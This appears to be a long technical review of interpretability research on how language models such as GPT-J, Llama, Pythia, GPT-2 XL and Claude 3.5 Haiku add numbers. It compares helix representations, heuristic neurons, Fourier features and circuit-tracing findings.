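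The late MLPs matter much less when GPT-J only has to copy a number or recall a fact. Their share was 8.7% for questions such as "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" and 4.2% for factual questions, such as which country a city is the capital of. The most influential parts of the MLP output also differed between tasks. In layer 19, half of the 400 most influential output entries for sums in digits were also among the top 400 for sums in words. The overlap with the number-copying task was only 22% to 23%, and the overlap with factual questions was no larger than chance.

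Pythia 2.8B solved only 0.9% of problems with three operands. After Stolfo and colleagues trained it on such problems, it solved 39.7%, and the share of the late MLPs rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

Later work narrowed down when the operands reach the last position. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) removed as much communication between positions as possible from Llama 3 8B while it added three numbers. For the first 15 layers, the paper replaced each token's vector with its average over other sums with the same token in that place, so the vector for 36 contained nothing about the other two numbers. After that, only the last position could read from the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. In the remaining 15 layers, it could not read from them. The reduced model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. Since no position before the last had access to two operands,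 Llama does not need to add the first two numbers early and the third one later.

The same reduced model did less well on other tasks. It kept 85.4% of the correct answers for sums of two numbers and only 31.2% for problems of the form A−B+C, which the full Llama 3 8B also handles poorly. Mamidanna and colleagues found similar routes in Pythia and GPT-J, but with weaker results.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary in three-digit sums. The answer moves to the last position in layer 16, counting from 0 (Yan counts from 1). Replacing the last position's vector with the one from another sum always produced the other sum's answer from the output of that layer onwards, and never did at earlier layers. Switching off attention in all layers after 16 left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, but switching it off in layer 16 as well reduced accuracy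 to about zero.

### 36+59 on four circles

These experiments show where the computation happens, but not what it is. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the MLPs turn the helix for a and the helix for b into the helix for a+b. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%, and all three did worse with larger numbers.

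For 36+59, the proposed computation looks like this:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | divisible by 5 |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | last digit 5 |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | rough size |

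The circles don't need a separate rule for carrying. On the circle of period 10, 6 plus 9 goes past the top and lands on 5, and on the circle of period 100 the whole numbers add to 95. But 95 and 195 fall at the same point on all four circles, because 100 is a multiple of every period. Two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198, so the model needs the line or something else to determine whether the sum is 100 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's neurons raise and lower the scores of possible answers with a period of 200, and they suggest that this separates the numbers below 100 from those above.

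### What the heads, MLPs and neurons do in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's. They divide its addition process into four stages. GPT-J first represents each operand as a helix at that operand's token position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 use these to build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

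Patching 20 of the 448 heads at the last position had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. To find out what each of the 20 does, Kantamneni and Tegmark compared its total effect on the right answer's logit with its direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through later layers. Heads that bring in the operands should have small direct effects and outputs that the helices for a and b describe well, while heads that help write the answer should have large direct effects and outputs that resemble the helix for a+b.

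Eleven heads bring in the operands, nine of them in layers 9 to 14. Five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the sum from earlier MLPs at the last position and pass it to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the heads' outputs with the fitted helices for their roles and blocked the answer-writing heads from affecting anything except the logits. This kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs. When they assigned every head to one of the two pure roles, 70% of the effect remained. Only the four mixed heads could help create the helix for the sum, so the MLPs must do most of that work.

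Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) was enough for 95% of the effect of patching them all. Up to MLP 18, the helix for a+b fits each MLP's output better than the previous one's, and most of the effect goes through later layers. From MLP 19 onwards, the helix fits less well and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. This change is the reason for separating a building stage from a reading stage, and it matches the layers that Stolfo and colleagues found with different prompts.

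Patching every neuron separately would have taken too long, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, which indicate how much a small change in the neuron would change the output. They kept the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the others to their average values. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

They then looked at what goes into these neurons. A neuron's preactivation is the weighted sum of the residual stream that it calculates before applying its fixed function. If the residual stream contains helices for a, b and a+b, the preactivation should be a mixture of their parts:

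N(a, b) = Σ [c(t) t + Σ c(T, t) cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T)]

The outer sum runs over t = a, b and a+b, and the inner one over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The c's are the strengths of the terms and the d's are their starting points. Each neuron has 27 adjustable values, fitted to 10,000 addition problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real preactivations with these fitted ones, again holding all other neurons at their averages. This gave about 75% of the performance of the real preactivations. In MLPs 14 to 18, the fits depended mainly on the terms for a and b, and in later MLPs mainly on those for a+b.

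GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the stage that reads the answer from the helix, rather than to the model dropping a carry while it builds the helix for the sum. They found no significant sign that answers 10 too low are especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as dropped carries would predict. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 score high when the answer is 95. The logits also fall slightly as the candidate answers get larger, which would explain why GPT-J's errors are more often too low than too high.

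### The same helix from different procedures

Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence that all three models use the Clock comes from the vector at the last position. They patched in a helix fitted to the sum, which uses only nine directions. At some layers of GPT-J, this restored the right answer better than patching in the first 27 PCA directions. The later layers can therefore use a sum in the form of a helix to produce the answer.

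It does not show how the model got there. A model could arrive at 95 by any procedure, even by looking it up, and then store it in the same format as every other number. The helix for a+b would fit equally well. The circle of period 10 makes the problem concrete. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of 36, (−0.81, −0.59), by those of 59, (0.81, −0.59):

cos: (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1

sin: (−0.59)(0.81) + (−0.81)(−0.59) = 0

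This is the point at 180°, which represents the last digit 5. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives (0, −0.59), at 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, which is the same as 180°, so a researcher who looks only at the finished sum sees the same point in both cases.

The inputs to the MLPs don't settle the question either. In the small networks that run the Clock, attention performs the multiplication. In GPT-J, the MLPs do most of the work of combining a and b, and the formula for their preactivations adds a part that depends on a to a part that depends on b. The Pizza also starts by adding two points on a circle. The neurons' activation function could still produce products from that sum, so this is not evidence against the Clock, but GPT-J is less like the original Clock networks than the shared name suggests. In the small networks, the decisive clue was whether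 the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a−b, and the formula fitted to GPT-J has no term for that difference.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities behind the Clock, but they could not isolate that computation. They point out that even small networks can double an angle in complicated ways. In a blog post about the paper, they add that language models probably combine several algorithms.

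"The Clock" therefore has a looser meaning for these models than for the small networks. GPT-J fits the wide sense of the term well, since it has two operands on circles and ends up with their sum on the same circles. The narrow sense requires the model to multiply coordinates, which remains a hypothesis for GPT-J.

### Llama's gated neurons

The case is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix describes its operands well, but the helix for a+b does much less to restore the right answer at the last position than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark's untested explanation is that Llama's gated MLPs may allow algorithms that the simpler MLPs do not. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who describe neurons in Llama 3 8B that follow simple rules and have patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

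The way Llama stores the answer may also matter. Yan found that the direction in the residual stream that represents each digit of a sum depends on the next higher digit. For example, Yan could change 423 into 453 with directions learned from other sums in the 400s, but directions from a different hundred failed unless Yan first rotated them with a map fitted to the two sets. This rotation is unrelated to adding angles. But if the directions for the last digit also change with the tens digit, as Yan found, a single fixed circle can only approximate them.

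A gated neuron has two inputs where a neuron in GPT-J has one. It takes two different weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a function that is close to zero for most negative values, and multiplies the two results:

activation = f(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the vector in the residual stream, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. If g responds to one operand and u to the other, the neuron multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. The Clock requires this kind of multiplication, so gates could just as well make it easier to implement.

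Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add by rotating numbers. They gave the model plain sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?". To answer that question, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it also represents the months on a circle of 12 and could in principle find the answer by turning that circle. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama usually answered "February". Patching from months into plain addition gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, but sometimes with an extra 100, so that 14 became 114. All the circles they found have periods that divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every one of them.

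Llama's mistakes also suggest that it does not add months by rotating around a circle, since rotating past December would be no harder than rotating past June. It was always right when the answer fell in the same year, as in three months after June, but right only 55% of the time when the answer fell in the next year.

The addition takes place largely in the MLP of layer 18, soon after the operands arrive. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of that MLP, whose outputs point mostly in the directions that represent the sum. Setting them to zero reduced Llama's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. Most of the additional errors were in sums of two large numbers, so the 28 may leave out some neurons with long periods.

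The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's activity repeats with its period, and its output lies on the circle of the same period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, describes this as solving several small addition problems in parallel. For 6+8, the remainders are 0+0=0 modulo 2, 1+3=4 modulo 5 and 6+8=4 modulo 10. Each neuron adds an arrow on the circle, whose length depends on its activation. A group's arrows together point to the right remainder, and no single neuron gives the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows of the period-10 neurons add up to one that points to 2, the last digit of 22.

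The short periods help separate the right month from its neighbours. Two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and when Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, some of the probability moved from the right month to the months next to it.

For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that responds mainly to one operand and a second input that responds mainly to the other. In one of them, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second input responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. This is the clearest sign of multiplication between two operands in any of the three models, though a neuron that responds to certain remainders could also be described as following a rule.

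The results are less clear for plain sums, the task Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, where all 28 neurons respond to both operands through both inputs. Feucht and colleagues also searched the residual stream just before the layer 18 MLP for directions that encode only one operand. Swapping these directions between prompts gave the expected answer in 93% to 99% of cases for months, weekdays and hours, but only 62% to 64% for the operands of plain sums. After the MLP, swapping directions for the sum gave the expected answer in 96.6% of cases. Llama may already have started to combine the two numbers before layer 18, or it may encode them in a form that this search cannot separate.

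Finally, Feucht and colleagues tried to control the answer by moving the vector to a different sum on all the relevant circles at once. They found the circles with probes trained on plain addition, but the intervention also worked on average for months, weekdays and hours, though it failed on some prompts. For this to work, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. At their normal size, the circles may be too weak to override whatever else the later layers use, and Goodfire acknowledges that the account is incomplete for this reason.

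## Do language models add by combining many simple rules?

Some of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B seem to follow simple rules, and Nikankin and colleagues propose that language models do all their basic arithmetic this way. They propose that many neurons each respond to a simple property of the operands or the result, and each slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit. They call this a bag of heuristics because the rules act in parallel, not as steps in a procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark's Clock is a single procedure for every sum. Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and repeated their main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

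### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues chose 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, with operands from 0 to 300. They paired each prompt with a random one that has a different answer, such as "226−68=" with "21+17=". Then they patched one MLP or attention head at a time and measured the indirect effect, as Stolfo and colleagues had done.

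The resulting circuit contains all the MLPs but few heads. Its faithfulness averages 0.96. Six heads are enough for each operation except multiplication, which reaches only 0.90 even with 20. Three heads are used for all four operations. Head 16.21 copies from the first operand, head 15.13 from the second and head 2.2 from the operator. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked everything that earlier tokens had passed to the operand and operator positions, the circuit performed as well as before, so each of these heads passes on information about a single token.

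By then, the first MLP has added useful detail to the operands. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

Linear probes could read the answer only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for the calculation in the MLPs of the last 16 layers. They patched the neurons there one by one and ranked them by effect. For each operation, the top 200 neurons in each layer (about 1.5% of the layer, and 3,200 neurons in total) were enough for high faithfulness when all the others in those layers were held at their averages. The four operations use partly different neurons, and any two of their sets share on average 54% of their combined members.

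### How small boosts add up to 158

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron's input side its key, which detects a pattern in the prompt, and its output vector its value, which raises the scores of certain answers. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of tokens in that range. It is therefore active for 226−68, but it raises the scores of 157 and 168 as well as the correct answer, 158.

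Other neurons have to separate these candidates. The table shows a simplified case with four rules of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues found. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule about the result | 148 | 153 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
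| 5 in the tens place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each rule alone also fits other numbers, but only 158 fits all four. In the model, the boosts differ in size and many more neurons take part.

The rules in the table are direct heuristics, in which the neuron's activity depends on both operands and its output vector raises the scores of plausible answers. Indirect heuristics depend on a single operand. For example, "the first operand is even" applies to 226−68, but it cannot favour an even answer by itself, because 226−67 is odd. The output vectors of neurons with indirect heuristics often don't raise the scores of any sensible answers. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons supply information to later layers, where other neurons can combine it with the second operand.

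### Sorting neurons into types of rule

After looking at many activation patterns, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in a certain interval | Sums between 250 and 300 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with 6 in the tens place |
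| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | In subtraction, raises "0" |
| Multiple results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An algorithm then compared every important neuron with every rule. For the rule "result between 150 and 180" in subtraction, it works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. Multiply each activation by the amount by which the neuron's output vector raises the right answer for that pair. This step applies only to direct heuristics.
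3. Count the prompts that fit the rule. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 4,216.
4. Take the 4,216 prompts with the highest values from step 2 and calculate what share of them fit the rule.
5. Assign the rule to the neuron if the share is at least 0.6, which here means 2,530 prompts.

A neuron can match several rules. The algorithm found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 neurons in each operation, and the rest had patterns that Nikankin and colleagues could not interpret.

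The 91% calls for some caution because broad rules reach a threshold of 0.6 much more easily than narrow ones. About 9% of the subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score around 0.09. Half of the subtractions have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score around 0.5 on the rule "first operand even". Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule, since the modulo type alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, which can apply to either operand or to the result.

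*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) checks the modulo type in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It estimated how much each neuron contributes to the answer for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It then measured how well these contributions separate sums with a given property from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 0 or 1 is perfect. For each of the ten last digits, it found neurons that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. For remainders after division by 2 to 9, it found only one good neuron for 2 and one for 5. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Neurons for the tens digit were common but noisier, and they may instead respond to the rough size of the sum.

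These results confirm the rules for last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues classify as patterns. They cast doubt on rules about remainders after division by 3 or 7, at least for addition. Multiplication may be different. Nikankin and colleagues show a multiplication neuron that responds to multiples of 13 and raises the scores of 585, 936 and 546, all multiples of 13.

### What happens without the rules

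Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two ablations. In the first, they removed one rule at a time by setting all of its neurons to zero, then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on the prompts that fit the rule, and fell less on the others.

Accuracy fell much less than it would have if each rule were essential to the prompts that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons are inactive for many of the prompts that fit their rule, and each prompt fits several other rules that still favour the right answer.

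For each prompt, the second ablation removed the neurons that best match the rules that apply to its operands and correct answer. For 226−68, these would include neurons for even first operands and for results between 150 and 180. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply. The effect appeared in all four models and was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia or GPT-J.

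The second test shows that the labels predict which neurons matter for a given prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons work independently. Many of the removed neurons were chosen because they make the right answer more likely, so removing them would hurt performance however the model subtracts.

### Wrong answers and weak boosts

A bag of rules could fail on a prompt because too few rules apply to it, or because the rules that apply don't boost the right answer enough. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules matched the prompt, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. But those neurons' total boost to the right answer was slightly smaller. This may be because some neurons are inactive on prompts that fit their rules, or because their output vectors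 boost the right answer less than other answers in their range.

The finding is partly true by definition, because a model answers wrongly when the right answer scores lower than another token. It does show that at least part of the shortfall comes from the rule neurons, but the difference was small and the sample was only 100 prompts.

The four models also differ greatly in how often they are right. The table gives their accuracy for operands from 0 to 300:

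| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Division scores make the two weaker models look better than they are, because the first number is smaller than the second in half of the prompts, which makes the answer 0. GPT-J's 23% for addition is far below the 80.5% that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured on numbers below 100. The circuit search uses only prompts that a model answers correctly, so the subtraction circuit for Pythia describes only the 4% of prompts it gets right.

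### Rules during training

The small networks that learned modular addition memorized their training sums before they learned a general method. To see whether a language model changes in a similar way, Nikankin and colleagues studied saved versions of Pythia-6.9B. They examined one version every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the earliest version with good arithmetic, to the final version at step 143,000.

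Nikankin and colleagues found that the share of the final rule neurons that already matched their final rule grew steadily throughout training. Earlier versions of the model also had rule neurons that later lost their role, but the neurons that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution at each step. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer for each prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every version, so there was no sign of a second mechanism that could take over.

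This is good evidence that rules did not replace some other method between steps 23,000 and 143,000, but Pythia could have memorized sums before step 23,000. Nikankin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may settle on simple rules early and then keep reinforcing them. If so, better arithmetic might require changes to training or architecture.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

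If the rule neurons are a general mechanism for arithmetic, they should also work when the problem is not written as "226−68=". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote the same calculations as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when more neurons were included. Keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer was enough for almost full performance on addition and subtraction, even with all other late MLP neurons set to their averages.

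They then took problems that the model solves in one format but not in another, such as a subtraction that Llama might get right in a word problem but wrong in plain symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The same neurons therefore help produce the right answer in all three formats. The experiment does not show how they do this, because the copied activations come from a run where the model had already found the right answer.

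The neurons' rules varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though 53.9% did for addition. Naganna and colleagues emphasize a more lenient measure, by which the types assigned to a neuron in any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. Either the neurons respond somewhat differently to words and code, or the matching procedure gives unstable labels.

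### Neither an algorithm nor memorization?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a collection of memorized rules, something between a robust algorithm and a memorized table of answers. The evidence against a table is strong, because 3,200 neurons are enough to answer most of the 90,601 possible addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 300. A typical rule applies to hundreds or thousands of prompts.

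The case against an algorithm is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues argue that an algorithm would generalize to all prompts, whereas Llama makes mistakes. But a network can carry out an algorithm imprecisely, as GPT-J would if it used the Clock. Their main evidence is that the neurons follow many different rules with no apparent order, and they acknowledge that this could depend on the observer. People defined the types of rule from patterns they could recognize, so the analysis could miss an organization they did not look for.

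The analysis also assumes that a single neuron is the right unit to label. Many researchers avoid this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives some support for using single neurons. In the later layers of several model families, more than half of the active transcoder features closely match a single neuron. A neuron's strongest activations were also about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were harder. The weaker activations matter here because the matching procedure has to include half of all prompts for a broad rule, and many of those activate the neuron only weakly.

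### Is there an order in the bag?

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues argue in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) that the rules belong to separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. They gave Llama 3 8B three-digit additions without carries. For each digit place, they selected the neurons whose activity best distinguishes the possible digit sums, such as 7+1 from 4+3. They then swapped one group's activations between two prompts. If the ones-digit activations from 261+512=773 replace those in 347+231=578, the answer should become 573.

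This was the model's new answer in 51% of cases for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The other digits usually stayed the same. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups separate the digits, but they do not isolate a small mechanism, since on average 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of them.

Baeumel and colleagues examined the top 20 neurons of each group in each layer and found the same kinds of rule as Nikankin and colleagues, in the groups one would expect. For example, a neuron for even results was in the ones group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. On this view, the rules for 226−68 are organized by digit: "even" and "remainder 3 after division by 5" together fix the last digit, and the others fix the tens and hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

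They also examined whether models that read one digit per token work differently, a question Nikankin and colleagues had left open. Gemma 2 9B writes the hundreds digit first. At that step, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that nearly disappeared after a few layers, and none for the ones. The rules a model needs at each step therefore depend on how much of the answer it must produce at that step.

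Some of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B fit the rule types well. One is active when an even number and an odd number are added, and another only when both are even. But the neurons work in groups, one for each period, and Feucht and colleagues found that these groups write to directions at right angles to one another. This grouping is hard to reconcile with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which describes the rules as an unordered combination.

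A second method finds many of the 28 neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by a quick gradient-based estimate. The top 40 for addition included 17 of the 28, and the top 40 for weekdays included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues found for that task.

Removing the 28 neurons cost Llama 71 points of accuracy on addition. If the rules were independent and spread over 16 layers, the remaining ones should have compensated for much of that loss. Later neurons may depend on the sum that layer 18 produces. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct could tell ten neighbouring sums apart, such as 500 to 509, with nearly perfect accuracy from layer 19 onwards, but the logit lens did not rank the right answer first until layers 23 to 31. In the study by Naganna and colleagues,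 most of the labels on addition neurons also describe the result, not the operands. If the sum is mostly computed by layer 19, many of the later rules about results convert it into a token rather than help calculate it.

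## How do models find the size and the last digit of a sum in parallel?

Some of the rules Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B narrow down an answer by its size, such as "between 150 and 180", and others by its last digit. In GPT-2 XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found that these two kinds of information travel through the model separately. One pathway supplies the sum's approximate size, a second supplies its exact last digit or another remainder, and the model combines the two late in the computation.

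### Approximation and classification in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on addition until it answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. The operands ran from 0 to 260 so that every answer would be a single token, since the tokenizer has single tokens for numbers up to 520. The questions came in five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93" (108).

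They first applied the logit lens after each of the 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was rarely right but often within 10 of the answer, so the model seems to find the rough size of the answer before the exact number. They then distinguished two effects in what each layer adds to the logits. Approximation raises the scores of all numbers close to 108. Classification raises the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 after division by some number. For example, MLP layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers, and attention layer 40 raises the scores of numbers that match 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10, such as 98 and 118.

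A Fourier transform of the logits for the numbers 0 to 520 shows both effects as waves. Classification corresponds to short waves, and the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 fits twice into five numbers, so it also helps to identify the remainder modulo 5. Approximation corresponds to long waves, which only the MLPs produced strongly. For 15+93, the five strongest waves in the final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108.

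The long waves alone aren't enough to determine the exact answer because they are nearly flat around their peaks. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 is less than 0.01% lower at 107 and 109. When Zhou and colleagues kept only this wave in the output of every layer, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the right one. When they kept only the wave with period 2, the answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time.

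### Filtering out one kind of wave

To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. Their filter replaces an output vector with the nearest vector that has no effect on the number logits at the chosen periods. They drew the line at a period of about 10.4, so the short waves include period 10. Without a filter, accuracy was 99.7%. With one, it was:

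| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves (size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit the two roles. Without long waves from the MLPs, its answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves from the attention layers, its wrong answers were off by less than 6.

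Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention layers mainly classify. The evidence for the first claim is strong, since removing the long waves from attention layers barely hurts performance. The evidence for the second is less clear, because removing the short waves from both kinds of layer does much more damage than removing them from attention layers alone. The MLPs therefore carry remainders too, and can partly make up for the loss when only the attention layers lose their short waves.

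The filters also show only which layers write a remainder into the output, and an attention layer can write one that an earlier MLP computed. Some late heads in GPT-J pass on a finished sum this way, and late heads in GPT-2 XL may do the same.

### Models trained only on sums

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL on the same additions from random starting weights, without first training it on ordinary text. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its logits had no spikes at short periods. A single layer, MLP 40, determined the answer, and every answer was within 2 of the right one. This model had only the approximate pathway but still got most sums right, which shows that a precise enough estimate can often give the exact answer when the numbers are small.

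The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number vectors of the pretrained GPT-2, kept those fixed, and trained all the other weights from scratch, it learned faster and got every test sum right in each of five runs. The information about remainders therefore seems to come from the number vectors, which a model learns from ordinary text. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues later found that remainders were hardly readable in transformers trained only on sums whose numbers fit into one token.

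The pattern also appears without extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, four solved examples in the prompt and found spikes at the same periods. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, whose internal values are not public, the figures were 100%, 100% and 87%. A model would make such errors if its exact pathway worked and its approximate one failed, but it could also make them by getting one digit wrong for some other reason.

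### How to trace a single sum

Zhou and colleagues studied the combined output of whole layers. Anthropic has since published a method for following a computation through much smaller units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

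The method replaces the model's neurons with transcoder features. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

imitated output of MLP m = Σ (activity of feature × its output vector for MLP m)

where the sum runs over all features in layers up to m. The cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

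An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times the fixed weight between them. These effects add up because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and a rescaling step at the values they had in the real run. Whatever the transcoder fails to imitate enters the graph as an error node, which has no inputs and no interpretation. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then manually group the remaining features that play similar roles.

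They also need to know what each feature does. The usual way is to look at passages of text in which it is active, but addition allows a more complete check. Ameisen and colleagues ran "calc: a+b=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at "=" on a grid of 100 by 100 points. In such an operand plot, the shape shows the function:

| Shape in the operand plot | What the feature detects |
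|---|---|
| Band parallel to one side | One operand is near a certain number |
| Ten evenly spaced stripes parallel to one side | One operand has a certain last digit |
| One diagonal band | The sum is near a certain number |
| Evenly spaced diagonal lines | The sum has a certain last digit |
| Regular grid of dots | Both operands have certain last digits |

The researchers used the plots to correct several mistakes. For example, from text alone, they had thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was one for sums that end in 5.

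### The two pathways for 36+59

In Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=", the two operands feed several paths at once. On the approximate path, features for the operands' approximate sizes lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for last digits of 6 and 9 lead to a feature for 6+9, which leads to one for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

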